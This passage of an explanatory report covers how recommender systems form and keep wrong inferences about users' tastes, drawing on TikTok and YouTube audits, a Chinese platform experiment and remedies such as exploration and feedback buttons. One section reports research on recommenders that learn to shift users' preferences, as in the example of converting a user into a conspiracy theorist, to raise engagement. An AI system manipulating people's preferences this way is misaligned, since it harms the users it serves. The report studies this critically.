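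After each reaction, the system moves its prediction towards the user's actual preference, but that preference then moves further away. Kalimeris and colleagues proved that the user's vector grows longer at every step unless the user has no preferences at all. In their simulations, the user ended up liking some items almost always and the rest almost never.

This result follows directly from the assumption. The assumption also rules out an ordinary false like, because the model defines a person's true taste as the system's prediction plus a push in the same direction. The model therefore can't represent the person whose flatmate watched two videos, for whom the prediction was 0.75 and the true chance was 0.1. The theory describes what happens to people who follow the system's lead, but it doesn't show how many people do. Facebook (2021), where several of the researchers worked, was similarly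 cautious, saying that the finding holds "for certain user behaviors".

The simulations also show how a loop can spread across items. The researchers made 1% of 100,000 items problematic and simulated users who were inclined towards those items. The system gave them a growing share of its recommendations, even when the researchers cut them to 0.1% of the catalogue. It reached the problematic items through ordinary ones close to the user's initial tastes.

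Kalimeris and colleagues then ran a three-week trial on Facebook's video recommendations, with about 37,000 people in each group. If more than 25% of a person's videos over a week had contained borderline nudity, they cut the scores of such videos to a tenth for that person. These people saw progressively less of this content than the control group, and their interactions, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%. This suggests that the ranking had been giving them more of it than suited them. But this could happen if the ranking overestimated a stable taste, and the trial did not measure whether anyone's taste had grown.

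### When people also choose for themselves

People also search, follow links from friends and return to old favourites. In the feed model, these actions can correct a wrongly inferred dislike. Someone who lost the topic after two skips has an estimate of 1/4. If they look up one video and the system counts it, the estimate rises to 2/5, which is above the threshold, and the topic returns.

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) varied how often simulated people chose for themselves. The simulations started from the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of Last.fm, a music service, and covered the next two years with eight recommenders, retrained monthly. For each choice, a simulated person followed the recommender with a probability that was fixed within each run and ranged from 0 to 1 across runs. Otherwise they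 chose from a mixture of popular items, their own favourites and unfamiliar items.

The paradox in the title is that recommenders seem to widen what each person consumes while concentrating overall consumption on fewer items. The simulations reproduced this pattern when the researchers compared runs at the end of the two years. On Last.fm, people who relied more on recommendations spread their listening much more evenly. On Amazon this effect was small, but purchases became concentrated. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all items sell equally and close to 1 when a few account for nearly all sales. With one recommender, it rose from 0.71 with no reliance to 0.95 with full reliance.

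Over time, however, each person's consumption became less evenly spread at every level of reliance. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this to the feedback loop. But it happened even at zero reliance, so following recommendations cannot be the whole explanation. The way the simulated people choose for themselves probably explains part of it, since 40% of their options are things they already consume often. Some of the change may also be arithmetic, because if someone has played ten songs once each, their listening can only become less even.

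On Amazon, choosing for oneself limited how similar people's purchases became. With three of the recommenders, similarity more than doubled between no reliance on recommendations and full reliance. On Last.fm, choosing for oneself made little difference to similarity. Individual consumption still narrowed on both services, even when people chose for themselves.

Whether people skip recommendations they don't want matters most for claims that recommenders lead people to extreme content. Automated accounts that follow every recommendation end up with more partisan, conspiratorial or false material, but records of real users suggest that they mostly reach such content in other ways. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West used a simulation to reconcile these findings in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*. When simulated users chose items by how much they valued them, most users rarely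 picked extreme content, and the system could then learn to show less of it. An account that watches everything has a chance of 1 of choosing any topic it is shown, so it confirms whatever the system infers. An audit with such accounts will find feedback loops that many real people would break by skipping items.

### Which preferences should the system have learned?

If recommendations change what people want, a system can raise engagement by making its users easier to please. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, explain why a system that plans ahead has an incentive to do this. Some preferences are easier to satisfy, for example because more content suits them, and strong preferences may produce more engagement than mild ones. A system trained to maximise clicks over many months will favour changes in preferences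 that lead to more clicks, even if no designer intends them.

In their simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed a varied group of users towards the same preferences. A recommender that considered only the next click did so too, but less. The researchers' baseline was how preferences would drift under random recommendations. By a measure based partly on this drift, the long-term system scored 35% worse than the short-term one, which scored 40% worse than one penalised for changing users' preferences. The simulated users followed a theory of preference change from earlier work, and the researchers note that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

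Even a perfect measurement of someone's preferences would not settle which ones a system should satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories and would rate being shown one at −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them gets +800 from showing him ten such posts, so it will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead, and he will end up approving of his feed.

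Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this. But if the system first meets him when he already believes in conspiracy theories, it would try to keep him that way under the same rule. A therapy chatbot that learned a client's preferences at the start might also encourage unhealthy thinking that the client would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences count, and found that each either permits influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that the system can hardly act.

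It is impossible to tell from the numbers alone whether the change in preferences was good. If the posts were about opera, the same ratings could describe someone grateful to have acquired a new taste. Asking whether the person endorses the change has the same problem, because the recommendations may have changed what they endorse. A record of what the person wanted before the system began to influence them would show that their preferences had changed, but not whether the change was good.

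### A checklist for predicting the outcome

The answer usually comes from the first of these questions to get a yes.

| Question | If yes, expect the error to |
|---|---|
| Has a low estimate made the system stop showing the topic, or nearly stop? | Last, unless the person finds the topic another way and the system counts it |
| Does each response make the next one stronger, with no boredom or competing interest to pull it back? | Grow |
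| Does showing the topic, or putting it first, raise the chance of a watch above the threshold? | Last, and perhaps become true |
| Does the person respond to things they would not endorse? | Last, while the system becomes more certain |
| Do skips count for so little that the estimate will settle above the threshold? | Last |
| Is the answer to all of these no? | Fade, more slowly the more misleading responses there were |

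## Measuring how long inferences last on real platforms

Applying this checklist to TikTok or YouTube requires knowing how much a skip counts and when the system stops showing a topic. The companies don't publish these details, so researchers work them out from how feeds respond to behaviour. They use automated accounts, viewing histories donated by real users, and randomised experiments inside a platform.

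### What each design can show

A sock-puppet account is an automated account with scripted behaviour. Researchers can give two such accounts the same history and then change what one of them does. If their feeds then differ by more than chance would produce, the change in behaviour caused the difference.

However, chance alone produces large differences between feeds. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, repeated earlier audits in January and February 2025. The hashtags in the feeds of two accounts that behaved identically overlapped by 10% on average, compared with 35% in an audit about three years earlier.

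The platform may also fail to register what an account does. When Mosnar and colleagues requested their accounts' data from TikTok, the record of watched videos was almost complete, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. Ordinary accounts that used only the website had the same gap. TikTok banned five of the accounts during the audit and 15 more afterwards. The earlier audits found that following a creator influenced the feed most, while this one found that watching videos did. TikTok may have changed between audits, or the missing follows may explain the difference.

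Donated histories show what real people saw over several months. TikTok users, for example, can request their data and give it to researchers. According to *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), TikTok's viewing history goes back 180 days and gives only each video's address and the time the person started it. Researchers have to estimate watch time from the gap before the next video, so a video left playing unattended can look fully watched. People who donate are also unusual. That study invited 1,590 people to share their data, but only 430 signed up, and 203 of those never followed through.

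A more serious problem is that researchers don't assign the behaviour recorded in a donated history. If a topic appears less often after someone skips a video on it, the skip may be the cause, but the person may also have stopped searching for the topic or liking similar videos.

In a randomised experiment, the platform changes something for users chosen at random and compares them with everyone else. This gives the best evidence of cause and effect in real people. But outsiders depend on the platform to run the experiment, choose what to change and release the data. Both groups also usually share one recommender, so what it learns from one group can affect the other and make the effect of the change look smaller than it is.

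All three designs record behaviour, so none can establish whether an inference was wrong unless the researchers also know what the person wanted.

### How quickly YouTube dropped an old interest

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, had automated accounts replay the viewing histories of people in a panel of 87,988 Americans. For one experiment, they picked 44 histories with a lot of far-right content. Each account watched either 30 or 120 videos from one of these histories, then switched to the history of someone who watched moderate channels, so YouTube's inference about the account went out of date at a known moment.

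The researchers tracked YouTube's recommendations on the homepage and in the sidebar next to the video being watched. Within about 30 moderate videos, the sidebar's suggestions were indistinguishable from those a moderate viewer would get, whether the account had started with 30 far-right videos or 120. The homepage adapted more slowly. Its recommendations also became neutral on average after about 30 moderate videos, but a few far-right ones still appeared after 90. At that point, the homepage was still more partisan for accounts with the longer far-right history.

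The homepage probably reflects what YouTube had stored about the account better than the sidebar does. YouTube can fill the sidebar with videos similar to the current one, whatever the person watched last week. That would explain why the length of the history made no difference in the sidebar.

Besides skipping what they no longer wanted, these accounts watched dozens of videos of another kind, which gave YouTube plenty of evidence of a new interest. The researchers also compressed months of viewing into two or three days. If YouTube gives responses less weight as time passes, a real person's old interest might fade after fewer videos than it did here.

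In another experiment, accounts watched the first 60 videos in a real person's history and then followed only YouTube's recommendations. They went on to watch less partisan videos than the person did, and the gap was widest for the most partisan people. So YouTube's recommendations were, if anything, less partisan than these viewers' tastes.

The accounts ran in early 2023, so the results describe an earlier system. Hosseinmardi and colleagues apply them only to the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce viewing of borderline content. Their data also cover only desktop computers.

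### How many skips undo a watch on TikTok

Most people who tire of a topic skip its videos and hope it goes away. In December 2025 the Washington Post published an analysis of how well this works on TikTok, using the viewing histories of nearly 900 American users. The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted it as *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* Undoing the effect of watching one video in full took an average of 1.3 skips for cats or politics and 2.2 for mental health.

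For each video on a topic, the Post counted how many of the previous 50 videos shown to the person were on that topic, and how many of the next 50 were. It then averaged the difference separately for videos people skipped and videos they watched at least 90% of. The number of skips needed to undo one full watch is presumably the average rise after a full watch divided by the average fall after a skip. For example, using invented numbers, if the next 50 videos contain 0.65 more cat videos after a full watch and 0.5 fewer after a skip, then 0.65/0.5 = 1.3 skips undo one full watch.

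A TikTok spokesperson called the method incomplete and said it doesn't "reflect the reality of how our recommendation system works". The article gives no more specific objection, but the measure has several weaknesses.

The Post had no comparison group. Someone who has just received a diagnosis may watch a video about it, then search for more and share a few. The measure attributes the resulting rise to watching the first video. iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025) reports that TikTok's files omit both watch duration and presses of the "Not Interested" button, so the data can't fully separate these actions.

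People may also behave differently after skipping different topics. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who worked with the Post on a related project, suggested that mental health may be a topic "that a user only wants to engage with sometimes". A user like this might skip one video and watch the next two. The later watches would offset the skip, so it would appear to have little effect even if TikTok gave every skip the same weight.

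Fifty videos is also a short window. In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025) collected histories from 100 TikTok users, who saw an average of 332 videos a day. At that rate, 50 videos is less than a sixth of a day's viewing. The Post therefore measured how strongly the feed reacts later that day or the next, not whether the topic still appears a month later.

The article relies on interviews for evidence of lasting effects. Amy Russell, 35, spent two years learning about ADHD on TikTok, which led to a diagnosis and treatment that she is glad of. She now wants to see fewer of the videos, but skipping them doesn't seem to help, and about one in 11 videos in the feed she shared was about mental health. Ace Bannon, 19, became curious about autism because many of his best friends are autistic. TikTok then showed him video after video of autistic adults describing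 childhood trauma, which he hadn't been looking for.

Masood and colleagues found that most interests do not dominate a feed for long. They sorted videos into 100 groups by content and estimated how long each person spent on each group. On a typical day, a person's top five groups took up about half of their viewing time. Over 160 days, the top five took up only 22%, because different groups led on different days. Some of this drop comes from the method, since picking a new top five each day gives a larger share than keeping one list for months. An average can also hide a topic that stays in one person's feed, such as Russell's ADHD videos.

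The researchers also found that recommendations did not reflect likes and shares a person had just made. If TikTok takes longer to respond to some actions, a window of 50 videos will miss part of their effect.

### When a rival interest takes over

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, used 68 automated accounts to see which interests TikTok would reinforce. The main experiment, in September 2025, covered US politics, flat-earth beliefs, vaccines and climate change. Each account searched for its assigned topic and watched, liked and bookmarked 25 videos that matched its assigned position. After waiting a day, it scrolled through its feed for up to an hour a day for 15 days. A language model judged whether each video matched, and the account skipped those that did not.

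The accounts also watched every cooking video that came up, which gave TikTok a second, neutral interest to learn. When accounts had searched for both their topic and cooking at the start, about 70% of the videos in their feed soon matched their interests, but nearly all of those were about cooking. Watching another 25 videos on the assigned topic after three days hardly changed this.

For another 32 accounts, the researchers left cooking out of the initial searches. The results then depended heavily on the topic:

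| Topic | Videos on the topic in 15 days (eight accounts) | Compared with cooking |
|---|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 | Stayed ahead throughout |
| Flat earth | 735 | Overtaken after five days |
| Vaccines | 126 | Replaced by cooking |
| Climate change | 6 | Replaced by cooking |

TikTok kept reinforcing an interest in politics but almost stopped reflecting an interest in vaccines or climate change. Pecher and colleagues argue that popularity cannot fully explain the difference, because vaccine hashtags are also very popular. TikTok may deliberately limit topics that attract misinformation.

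The script may also have contributed to the dilution. An account assigned to support vaccination skipped videos that opposed it, which gave TikTok signs of disinterest in vaccines when the account was meant to be interested. Once vaccine videos became rare, the account had few chances to correct this, as with a false dislike in the feed model, while it watched each cooking video it was shown. These effects would look the same from outside as TikTok's policy, so the audit can't establish how much of the dilution the policy caused.

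In January 2026 the researchers ran four more accounts that were equally interested in left-leaning and right-leaning political videos. About 85% of the political videos TikTok recommended to them leaned left at first, and about 90% did by the end, nine days later. TikTok's recommendations matched the accounts' interest in politics but not their even split between left and right. The audit used only a few accounts over a few days, and the researchers note that political events at the time may explain the imbalance.

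### How watch time builds up a topic

*Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025) examined how an inference forms. The researchers started sessions from 1,000 videos on each of four topics and followed the next 50 recommendations. A script watched every video for three seconds in one condition, and for 3, 15 or 60 seconds in the other, depending on how relevant the title was. A language model scored relevance from 0 to 2, and the researchers added up the scores over each session.

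| Topic | Three seconds for every video | Longer for relevant videos |
|---|---|---|
| Russia in general | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| China in general | 5.1 | 12.9 |
| Russia–Ukraine war | 6.8 | 8.5 |
| South China Sea dispute | 5.1 | 5.8 |

Watching relevant videos for longer roughly doubled the total for the broad topics but made little difference for the narrow ones. This may be because the system generalised from a particular dispute to politics or the region at large, or because far more titles count as relevant to "Russia" than to one war. Even the highest total averages only about 0.3 out of 2 per video, so most recommendations had little to do with the topic.

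*Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) seems to contradict this. It found that relevance fell almost to zero at the first recommendation, whether the script watched for three seconds, 15 seconds or the full video. But if a script watches every video for the same length of time, its watch time contains no information about preferences. Dagtas and colleagues' script watched some videos longer than others, and the recommender could learn from the difference. Neither study tested what happens when a viewer loses interest, so they are evidence of how fast an inference builds up, not of how long it lasts.

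### One sleep reminder and eight weeks of effects

The best causal evidence of a lasting effect comes from an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, run from 29 April to 6 May 2022 and analysed in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026). The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a bonus to these videos' ranking scores for a random 10% of users. The bonus ended for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed, so nobody received more than one boosted video, while a typical user is shown about 400 videos a day.

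Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the boosted group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. Most of that group never saw a reminder, because they were not on the app at night or because other videos still ranked higher. The boost raised the share who saw one from 2.3% to 18.5%. If all the extra use came from people who saw a reminder only because of the boost, their night use nearly doubled.

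The effect shrank after the campaign but did not disappear. The researchers also analysed use by week, which gives a slightly different figure for the campaign itself:

| Week | Extra night use | Extra total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 13.8% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| 6 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 8 | 3.6% | No clear difference |

Time spent on live streams, which the boosted ranking did not cover, did not change. Among people who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, night use fell by about 2%, a result of borderline statistical significance. So the reminders may have slightly reduced night use in this group, as intended.

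### The inaction zone

To explain how one video could have such a lasting effect, Luo and colleagues propose that a recommender can hold a wrong estimate even while evidence against it keeps arriving. In their model, the system combines its old estimate of a person's taste with new evidence:

new estimate = (1 − ω) × old estimate + ω × true taste

Here ω, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the new evidence. The system changes what it recommends only if the new estimate differs from the old one by more than a threshold:

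ω × |true taste − old estimate| > threshold

The inaction zone is the range of changes too small to matter. The threshold represents the cost of retraining and other reasons not to react to every small signal.

Suppose celebrity videos make up 10% of someone's feed, the ideal share is 50%, and the threshold is 10 percentage points. Ordinary use produces few responses to celebrity videos, so ω might be 0.1. The estimate would then move by only 4 points, which is below the threshold, so the system would leave the feed unchanged. If a campaign shows the person more of these videos and raises ω to 0.5, the estimate moves by 20 points. The system then raises the share to 30%, and the change lasts after the campaign ends.

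In this model, a false dislike lasts because new evidence is too weak to trigger a change, whereas in the feed model it lasts because there is no new evidence. The researchers did not observe such a threshold in the platform's software, and they present the model as a simplification.

### A hidden preference, an advertisement or an overgeneralisation

Luo and colleagues believe that the campaign revealed a hidden preference: the system had been showing some people too few celebrity videos, and it corrected this when they responded to the reminders. As evidence, they show that the mix of recommended videos changed and stayed changed. Categories gained more if people who liked celebrity videos before the experiment also tended to see a lot of videos in those categories.

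The table shows some of these changes over the eight weeks after the campaign. They are relative changes, so a 3.9% rise in games' share of recommendations takes it from 3.92% to 4.07%.

| Category | Share of recommendations in the control group | Change in that share | Change in how often people played what was recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.9% | +1.4% |
| Astrology and fortune-telling | 0.18% | +3.0% | +1.7% |
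| Anime | 3.19% | +2.5% | +0.9% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +0.6% | +0.8% |
| Dance | 1.90% | −0.7% | No clear change |
| Books | 1.26% | −2.4% | +0.6% |

Games gained over six times as much as celebrity videos, although we would expect celebrity videos to gain most if the system had detected a hidden taste for celebrities. If the whole shift came from the roughly 16% of users who saw a reminder because of the boost, games' share of their recommendations rose by about a quarter, and celebrity videos' share by less than 4%.

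Another possibility is that the reminders worked as advertisements, making people keener on celebrities and related subjects. To test this, the researchers split what people played into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that the person plays

The platform determines which videos are recommended, and the share of them that gets played depends on the person. After an advertisement for celebrity content, people played a slightly larger share of recommended videos in nearly every category. This increase should have been largest in the categories most similar to celebrity content, but it had no clear link to similarity (p = 0.23). The recommendations themselves did follow similarity closely (p < 0.001).

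This is reasonable evidence against advertising as the main cause, but the two parts are not independent. People also play more of the videos they are offered if the platform picks better ones within each category, which is how Luo and colleagues explain the general rise. A reminder that made people fonder of the app as a whole could have the same effect, although it should then have raised live-stream viewing too. People may also have got into the habit of staying up later.

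The third possibility is overgeneralisation across items. One response to a famous face may have led the system to recommend more games, astrology and anime, because other people who watch celebrities also watch those. If people hadn't wanted the extra games, we would expect them to play a smaller share of the games recommended to them. They played a slightly larger share, so the generalisation was good by the platform's own measure.

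Playing a video at three in the morning doesn't mean that a person endorses having it in their feed. Nobody asked these users whether they were glad of the extra hours, and Luo and colleagues leave the effect on their welfare as an open question. The split helps to separate changes in recommendations from changes in how people respond, but it can't show whether the system found a hidden preference or learned to exploit a weakness.

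The category figures are also less certain than the effect on night use. The analysis counts each day of a person's viewing as a separate observation, but one person's days resemble each other, so small differences look more significant than they are. The rise in games was almost the same during the campaign (3.85%) as over the following eight weeks (3.89%), while the extra night use shrank by three-quarters. A lasting update to the recommender could produce this pattern, but so could a difference between the groups' tastes from the start. The published checks compare the groups' demographics and time on the app before the campaign, not the mix of videos. A check of the first video in each session on the first day found no systematic difference, but it used much less data.

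Luo and colleagues also expected the recommendations to change most for people who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos, because the system would be least sure about them. The estimates fit this prediction, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Design | Platform and date of data | Result | Outcome measured |
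|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | Automated accounts replaying real histories | YouTube, early 2023 | Sidebar dropped an old interest within about 30 videos, homepage more slowly | Videos recommended |
| Washington Post, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | Donated histories | TikTok, 2024 | 1.3 skips undid a watch for cats or politics, 2.2 for mental health | Videos shown, before and after |
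| Pecher and colleagues | Automated accounts with assigned interests | TikTok, September 2025 and January 2026 | Cooking and US politics reinforced, vaccines and climate change diluted | Videos recommended |
| Dagtas and colleagues | Automated logged-out sessions | YouTube Shorts, 2025 | Longer watching built up broad topics more than narrow ones | Relevance of recommended videos |
| Luo and colleagues | Randomised experiment | Chinese short-video platform, 2022 | One boosted video raised night use for eight weeks | Time on the app, videos recommended and played |

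Civic Tech Field Guide's *Spending hours on TikTok?* quotes the Post as saying that its data covers six months of the previous year.

Political videos faded from YouTube's recommendations in Hosseinmardi and colleagues' experiment but persisted on TikTok in Pecher and colleagues' audit. The accounts' viewing behaviour explains some of this disagreement. The YouTube accounts had stopped watching far-right videos, while the TikTok accounts watched every political video that matched their views. The YouTube experiment therefore tested whether recommendations for a topic fade after a person drops the interest, while the TikTok audit tested whether they increase when the person keeps it up.

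How long an inference lasts depends on the topic, even on a single platform. TikTok kept recommending mental health videos in the Post's data but not vaccine videos in the audit, although both topics concern health. The company may treat the two topics differently, or people may find videos about their own mental health harder to skip.

Where recommendations appear also matters. YouTube's sidebar can draw on the current video, whereas a homepage relies more on the stored profile. TikTok's main feed plays one video after another, so every recommendation gets at least a moment's attention, and TikTok records every skip as a response. A video passed over on a homepage is weaker evidence, since the person may not have noticed it.

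The length of the history probably explains part of the difference between the audits and the interviews. Pecher and colleagues built up each assigned interest with 25 videos in a day, whereas Amy Russell's history contained two years of ADHD videos. On YouTube's homepage, the change was slower after 120 videos than after 30. By the feed model's calculation, an estimate based on hundreds of watches should take far more than two skips to undo.

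Real people are also less consistent than scripts. An account scripted to drop a topic never watches another video on it, but Russell may well watch one by accident, out of boredom or because a friend sent it. Researchers could measure how much this matters by applying Hosseinmardi and colleagues' method to donated TikTok histories. Two accounts would replay six months of one person's viewing. One would then skip every further video on the topic, while the other would keep watching and skipping as irregularly as the person did.

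## Correcting a wrong inference

Amy Russell tried to get rid of ADHD videos by skipping them, but a skip is a weak correction because people also skip videos they would have liked on another day. A system can make a stronger correction on its own by giving old evidence less weight or by showing items that the current profile does not favour. Users can make one by pressing a button, resetting their feed, editing their profile or answering a question the system asks.

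| Who acts | Remedy | Repairs errors across items? | Across situations? | Across time? | Across levels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Fading of old evidence | Only once misleading responses stop | No | Yes | No |
| System | Exploration | Yes | Only if it also varies the situation | Finds new and dormant interests | No |
| User | Buttons | Yes, with enough presses | No | Yes | No |
| User | Reset | Until similar evidence builds up again | No | Yes | Until similar evidence builds up again |
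| User | Edited profile | Yes | If entries can state a condition | Yes | If the profile lists values |
| Both | Questions | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the person knows the answer |

Most remedies weaken or delete a preference, which doesn't help when the preference is right but the system applies it in the wrong situation. Someone who loves spicy food still loves it when they have a guest who doesn't, so the system has to decide when the preference applies, as an assistant does with its memories.

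### Letting old evidence fade

A system can halve the weight of each response at regular intervals. Suppose the feed model does this every week. If someone skips the first two videos on a topic, the estimate falls to 0.25, just below the threshold of 0.3. As the skips lose weight, the estimate drifts back towards its starting value of 0.5. It passes the threshold after about four days, and the topic returns.

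Fading also helps the system correct a false like faster. If the system shows five videos a day, the person whose flatmate watched 30 videos stops seeing the topic after about 59 showings instead of 107.

The drawback is that correct evidence fades just as fast. The topic also keeps returning to people who skipped it because they dislike it, and someone who bakes only in December has almost no baking left on record by the following December. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) describes a recommender with a "severe recency bias" of this kind. In a live experiment, a language model summarised each person's watch history, and the service used the summaries to bring back dormant interests and suggest new ones. This produced tiny but statistically significant gains: the number of topics people engaged with rose by 0.04%, and the number of users with several lasting topics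 rose by 0.03%.

### What exploration costs and gains

Exploration means showing items that the current profile does not favour and learning from the response. It is the main remedy for a false dislike, which otherwise lasts because the system has stopped collecting evidence.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a feed has dropped a topic for many people after each of them skipped it twice. Some are interested and would watch half of the topic's videos, while the rest would watch one in ten. People watch 30% of whatever the feed shows instead. Showing the topic once more therefore gains an average of 0.2 watches with an interested person and loses 0.2 with an uninterested one. Half of the interested people watch the video, which restores the topic. If it stays for 20 more showings, each of those people gains another 4 watches on average, so the total gain per interested person averages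 2.2. If we ignore uninterested people who watch by accident, the extra showing is worthwhile when the feed dropped the topic by mistake for at least one in twelve people.

Exploration tends to look bad in short tests because the loss comes before the gain. With the same numbers, if one dropped topic in ten was a mistake, the first showing loses 0.16 watches per person, but exploration eventually gains 0.04.

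A system can limit the downside of exploring by doing it mostly where it is uncertain. One common method, Thompson sampling, draws a random value from the range of plausible estimates and acts on that value instead of the average. After two skips in the feed model, the range is wide, and a draw exceeds the threshold about 34% of the time. After 20 skips in a row, only about one draw in 1,800 exceeds it.

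In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested exploration at Google on one of the largest short-video platforms. An ordinary experiment would have missed part of the benefit, because a video that became popular through exploration in one group could also reach the other group. So the researchers divided the videos as well as the users, for example by giving 5% of users access to only 5% of the videos. One group's feed reserved some slots for new and little-seen videos. Over three months, about 50% more videos in that group became popular without further help.

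To test whether a larger supply of such videos matters to users, Su and colleagues removed a random part of the catalogue for some people for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users, estimated with a model that predicts survey answers, fell, and the loss grew over time. They infer that exploration benefits users in the long run by enlarging the catalogue.

These two experiments provide little evidence about correcting a profile. The reserved slots went to videos similar to what each person had already watched, so the experiments tested the videos more than the system's inferences about the person. In a more relevant third experiment, the system ranked videos for six weeks using random draws that varied more where its predictions were less certain. People responded positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users rose steadily.

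Pinterest also found that exploration had short-term drawbacks, but that later gains in retention outweighed them. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a long-running experiment in which one group sees only content that existed when the experiment began. The other group also sees new content, but an equal amount of content is removed at random so that both groups have the same quantity to choose from. This too is mainly evidence about new content.

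*PIE* (2023) reports a four-week trial on Facebook Watch that explored people's interests directly and measured the effects of showing unfamiliar videos and learning from the responses separately. Showing the videos without learning from the responses raised a measure of connections between users and creators by 0.55%, and doing both raised it by 3.5%. Learning from other people's exploration without showing unfamiliar videos had no clear effect. Total viewing and retention did not change significantly in the group that had both, though four weeks may be too short for such changes to appear.

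Longer trials are rare; platforms usually run short ones and extrapolate. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which draws on discussions with people from the industry, at least seven platforms run some experiments lasting three months or more.

People also differ in how much novelty they want. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) found that additional exploration stops helping users with short histories sooner than it stops helping others. A system has the least data on these users, so it can't simply explore most where data is scarcest. One option is to explore when the person seems to be in the mood for it. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) reports that when a service varied its recommendations according to whether people seemed to want something new or familiar, its measure of enjoyment rose by 0.09% and its daily users by 0.05%.

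### Why two studies of the same buttons disagree

Two studies that tested YouTube's controls within a few months of each other reached nearly opposite conclusions. For Mozilla's 2022 study *Does this button work?*, volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Mozilla randomly assigned each volunteer's button to send YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, for a control group, none. Research assistants then judged whether later recommendations were too similar to the rejected videos.

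Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used automated accounts in August 2022 to test ways of removing a topic from YouTube's recommendations. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics, such as right-wing politics or criticism of religion, and then tried a single removal method 40 times.

| | Mozilla | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
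| Who gave feedback | 6,147 volunteers | 139 automated accounts, including controls |
| Amount of feedback | About five rejected videos per person, on any subject | 40 attempts in a row on one topic |
| Other behaviour | Whatever people normally did | No further viewing of the topic, in most conditions |
| Where and when measured | Homepage and sidebar, over weeks | Homepage and sidebar, immediately afterwards |
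| Effect of "Not interested" | 11% of bad recommendations prevented | 88% of the topic removed from the homepage |
| Effect of "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| Effect of deleting from watch history | 29% | 77% |

The number of presses could account for most of the gap on "Not interested". Suppose each press removes the same fraction of the unwanted videos that remain. If five presses prevented 11%, 40 would prevent about 61%. But Mozilla's volunteers rejected videos on many different subjects, so they probably pressed the button only once for many of them. If a single press prevented 11%, 40 would prevent 99%. Liu and colleagues' 88% lies between these two estimates.

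Other differences support the same conclusion. The automated accounts had short histories, so there was less evidence to overcome. They also stopped watching the topic, whereas Mozilla's volunteers may have kept watching similar videos. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* acknowledges that such viewing might justify further recommendations and that one rejection may not be enough reason to suppress a whole topic.

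The controls' effect also depends on where the videos appear. Liu and colleagues found no significant effect in the sidebar beside a video on the topic. Mozilla's figures include the sidebar, where its *Meager and inadequate* also found the controls slightly less effective than on the homepage.

The two studies nearly agree about "Don't recommend channel", probably because it works at the first press but has little effect beyond the blocked channel. In Liu and colleagues' data, it removed almost every video from the blocked channels, but videos on the topic from other channels still made up between 16% and 24% of the homepage. After 40 presses of "Not interested", that share was between 0% and 10%. A correction also has to generalise, and it can do so too broadly or too narrowly. David Cohen's thumbs-down on Korean programmes was applied too narrowly, since it did not affect the Chinese news.

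A determined person could clear a topic from YouTube's homepage in 2022, but someone who pressed a feedback button now and then would have noticed little change. Many people never press one, and Liu and colleagues estimate that 44% of American adults who use YouTube did not know that "Not interested" existed. When Mozilla put a button directly on each video, people gave feedback about twice as often.

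### Buttons, sliders and resets on TikTok

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test on TikTok. They copied the viewing history of one automated account to several others, then had each copy behave differently. In a first test with cooking videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that watched each one but then marked it "Not interested". That last share was not clearly different from a new account's.

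The researchers then repeated the comparison five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. The button beat skipping in ten of the 15 runs and did about as well in the other five. After 200 videos, some accounts started watching the topic again. The table gives the number of runs in which these accounts soon got significantly more videos on the topic than accounts that kept rejecting it.

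| Topic | After skipping | After "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

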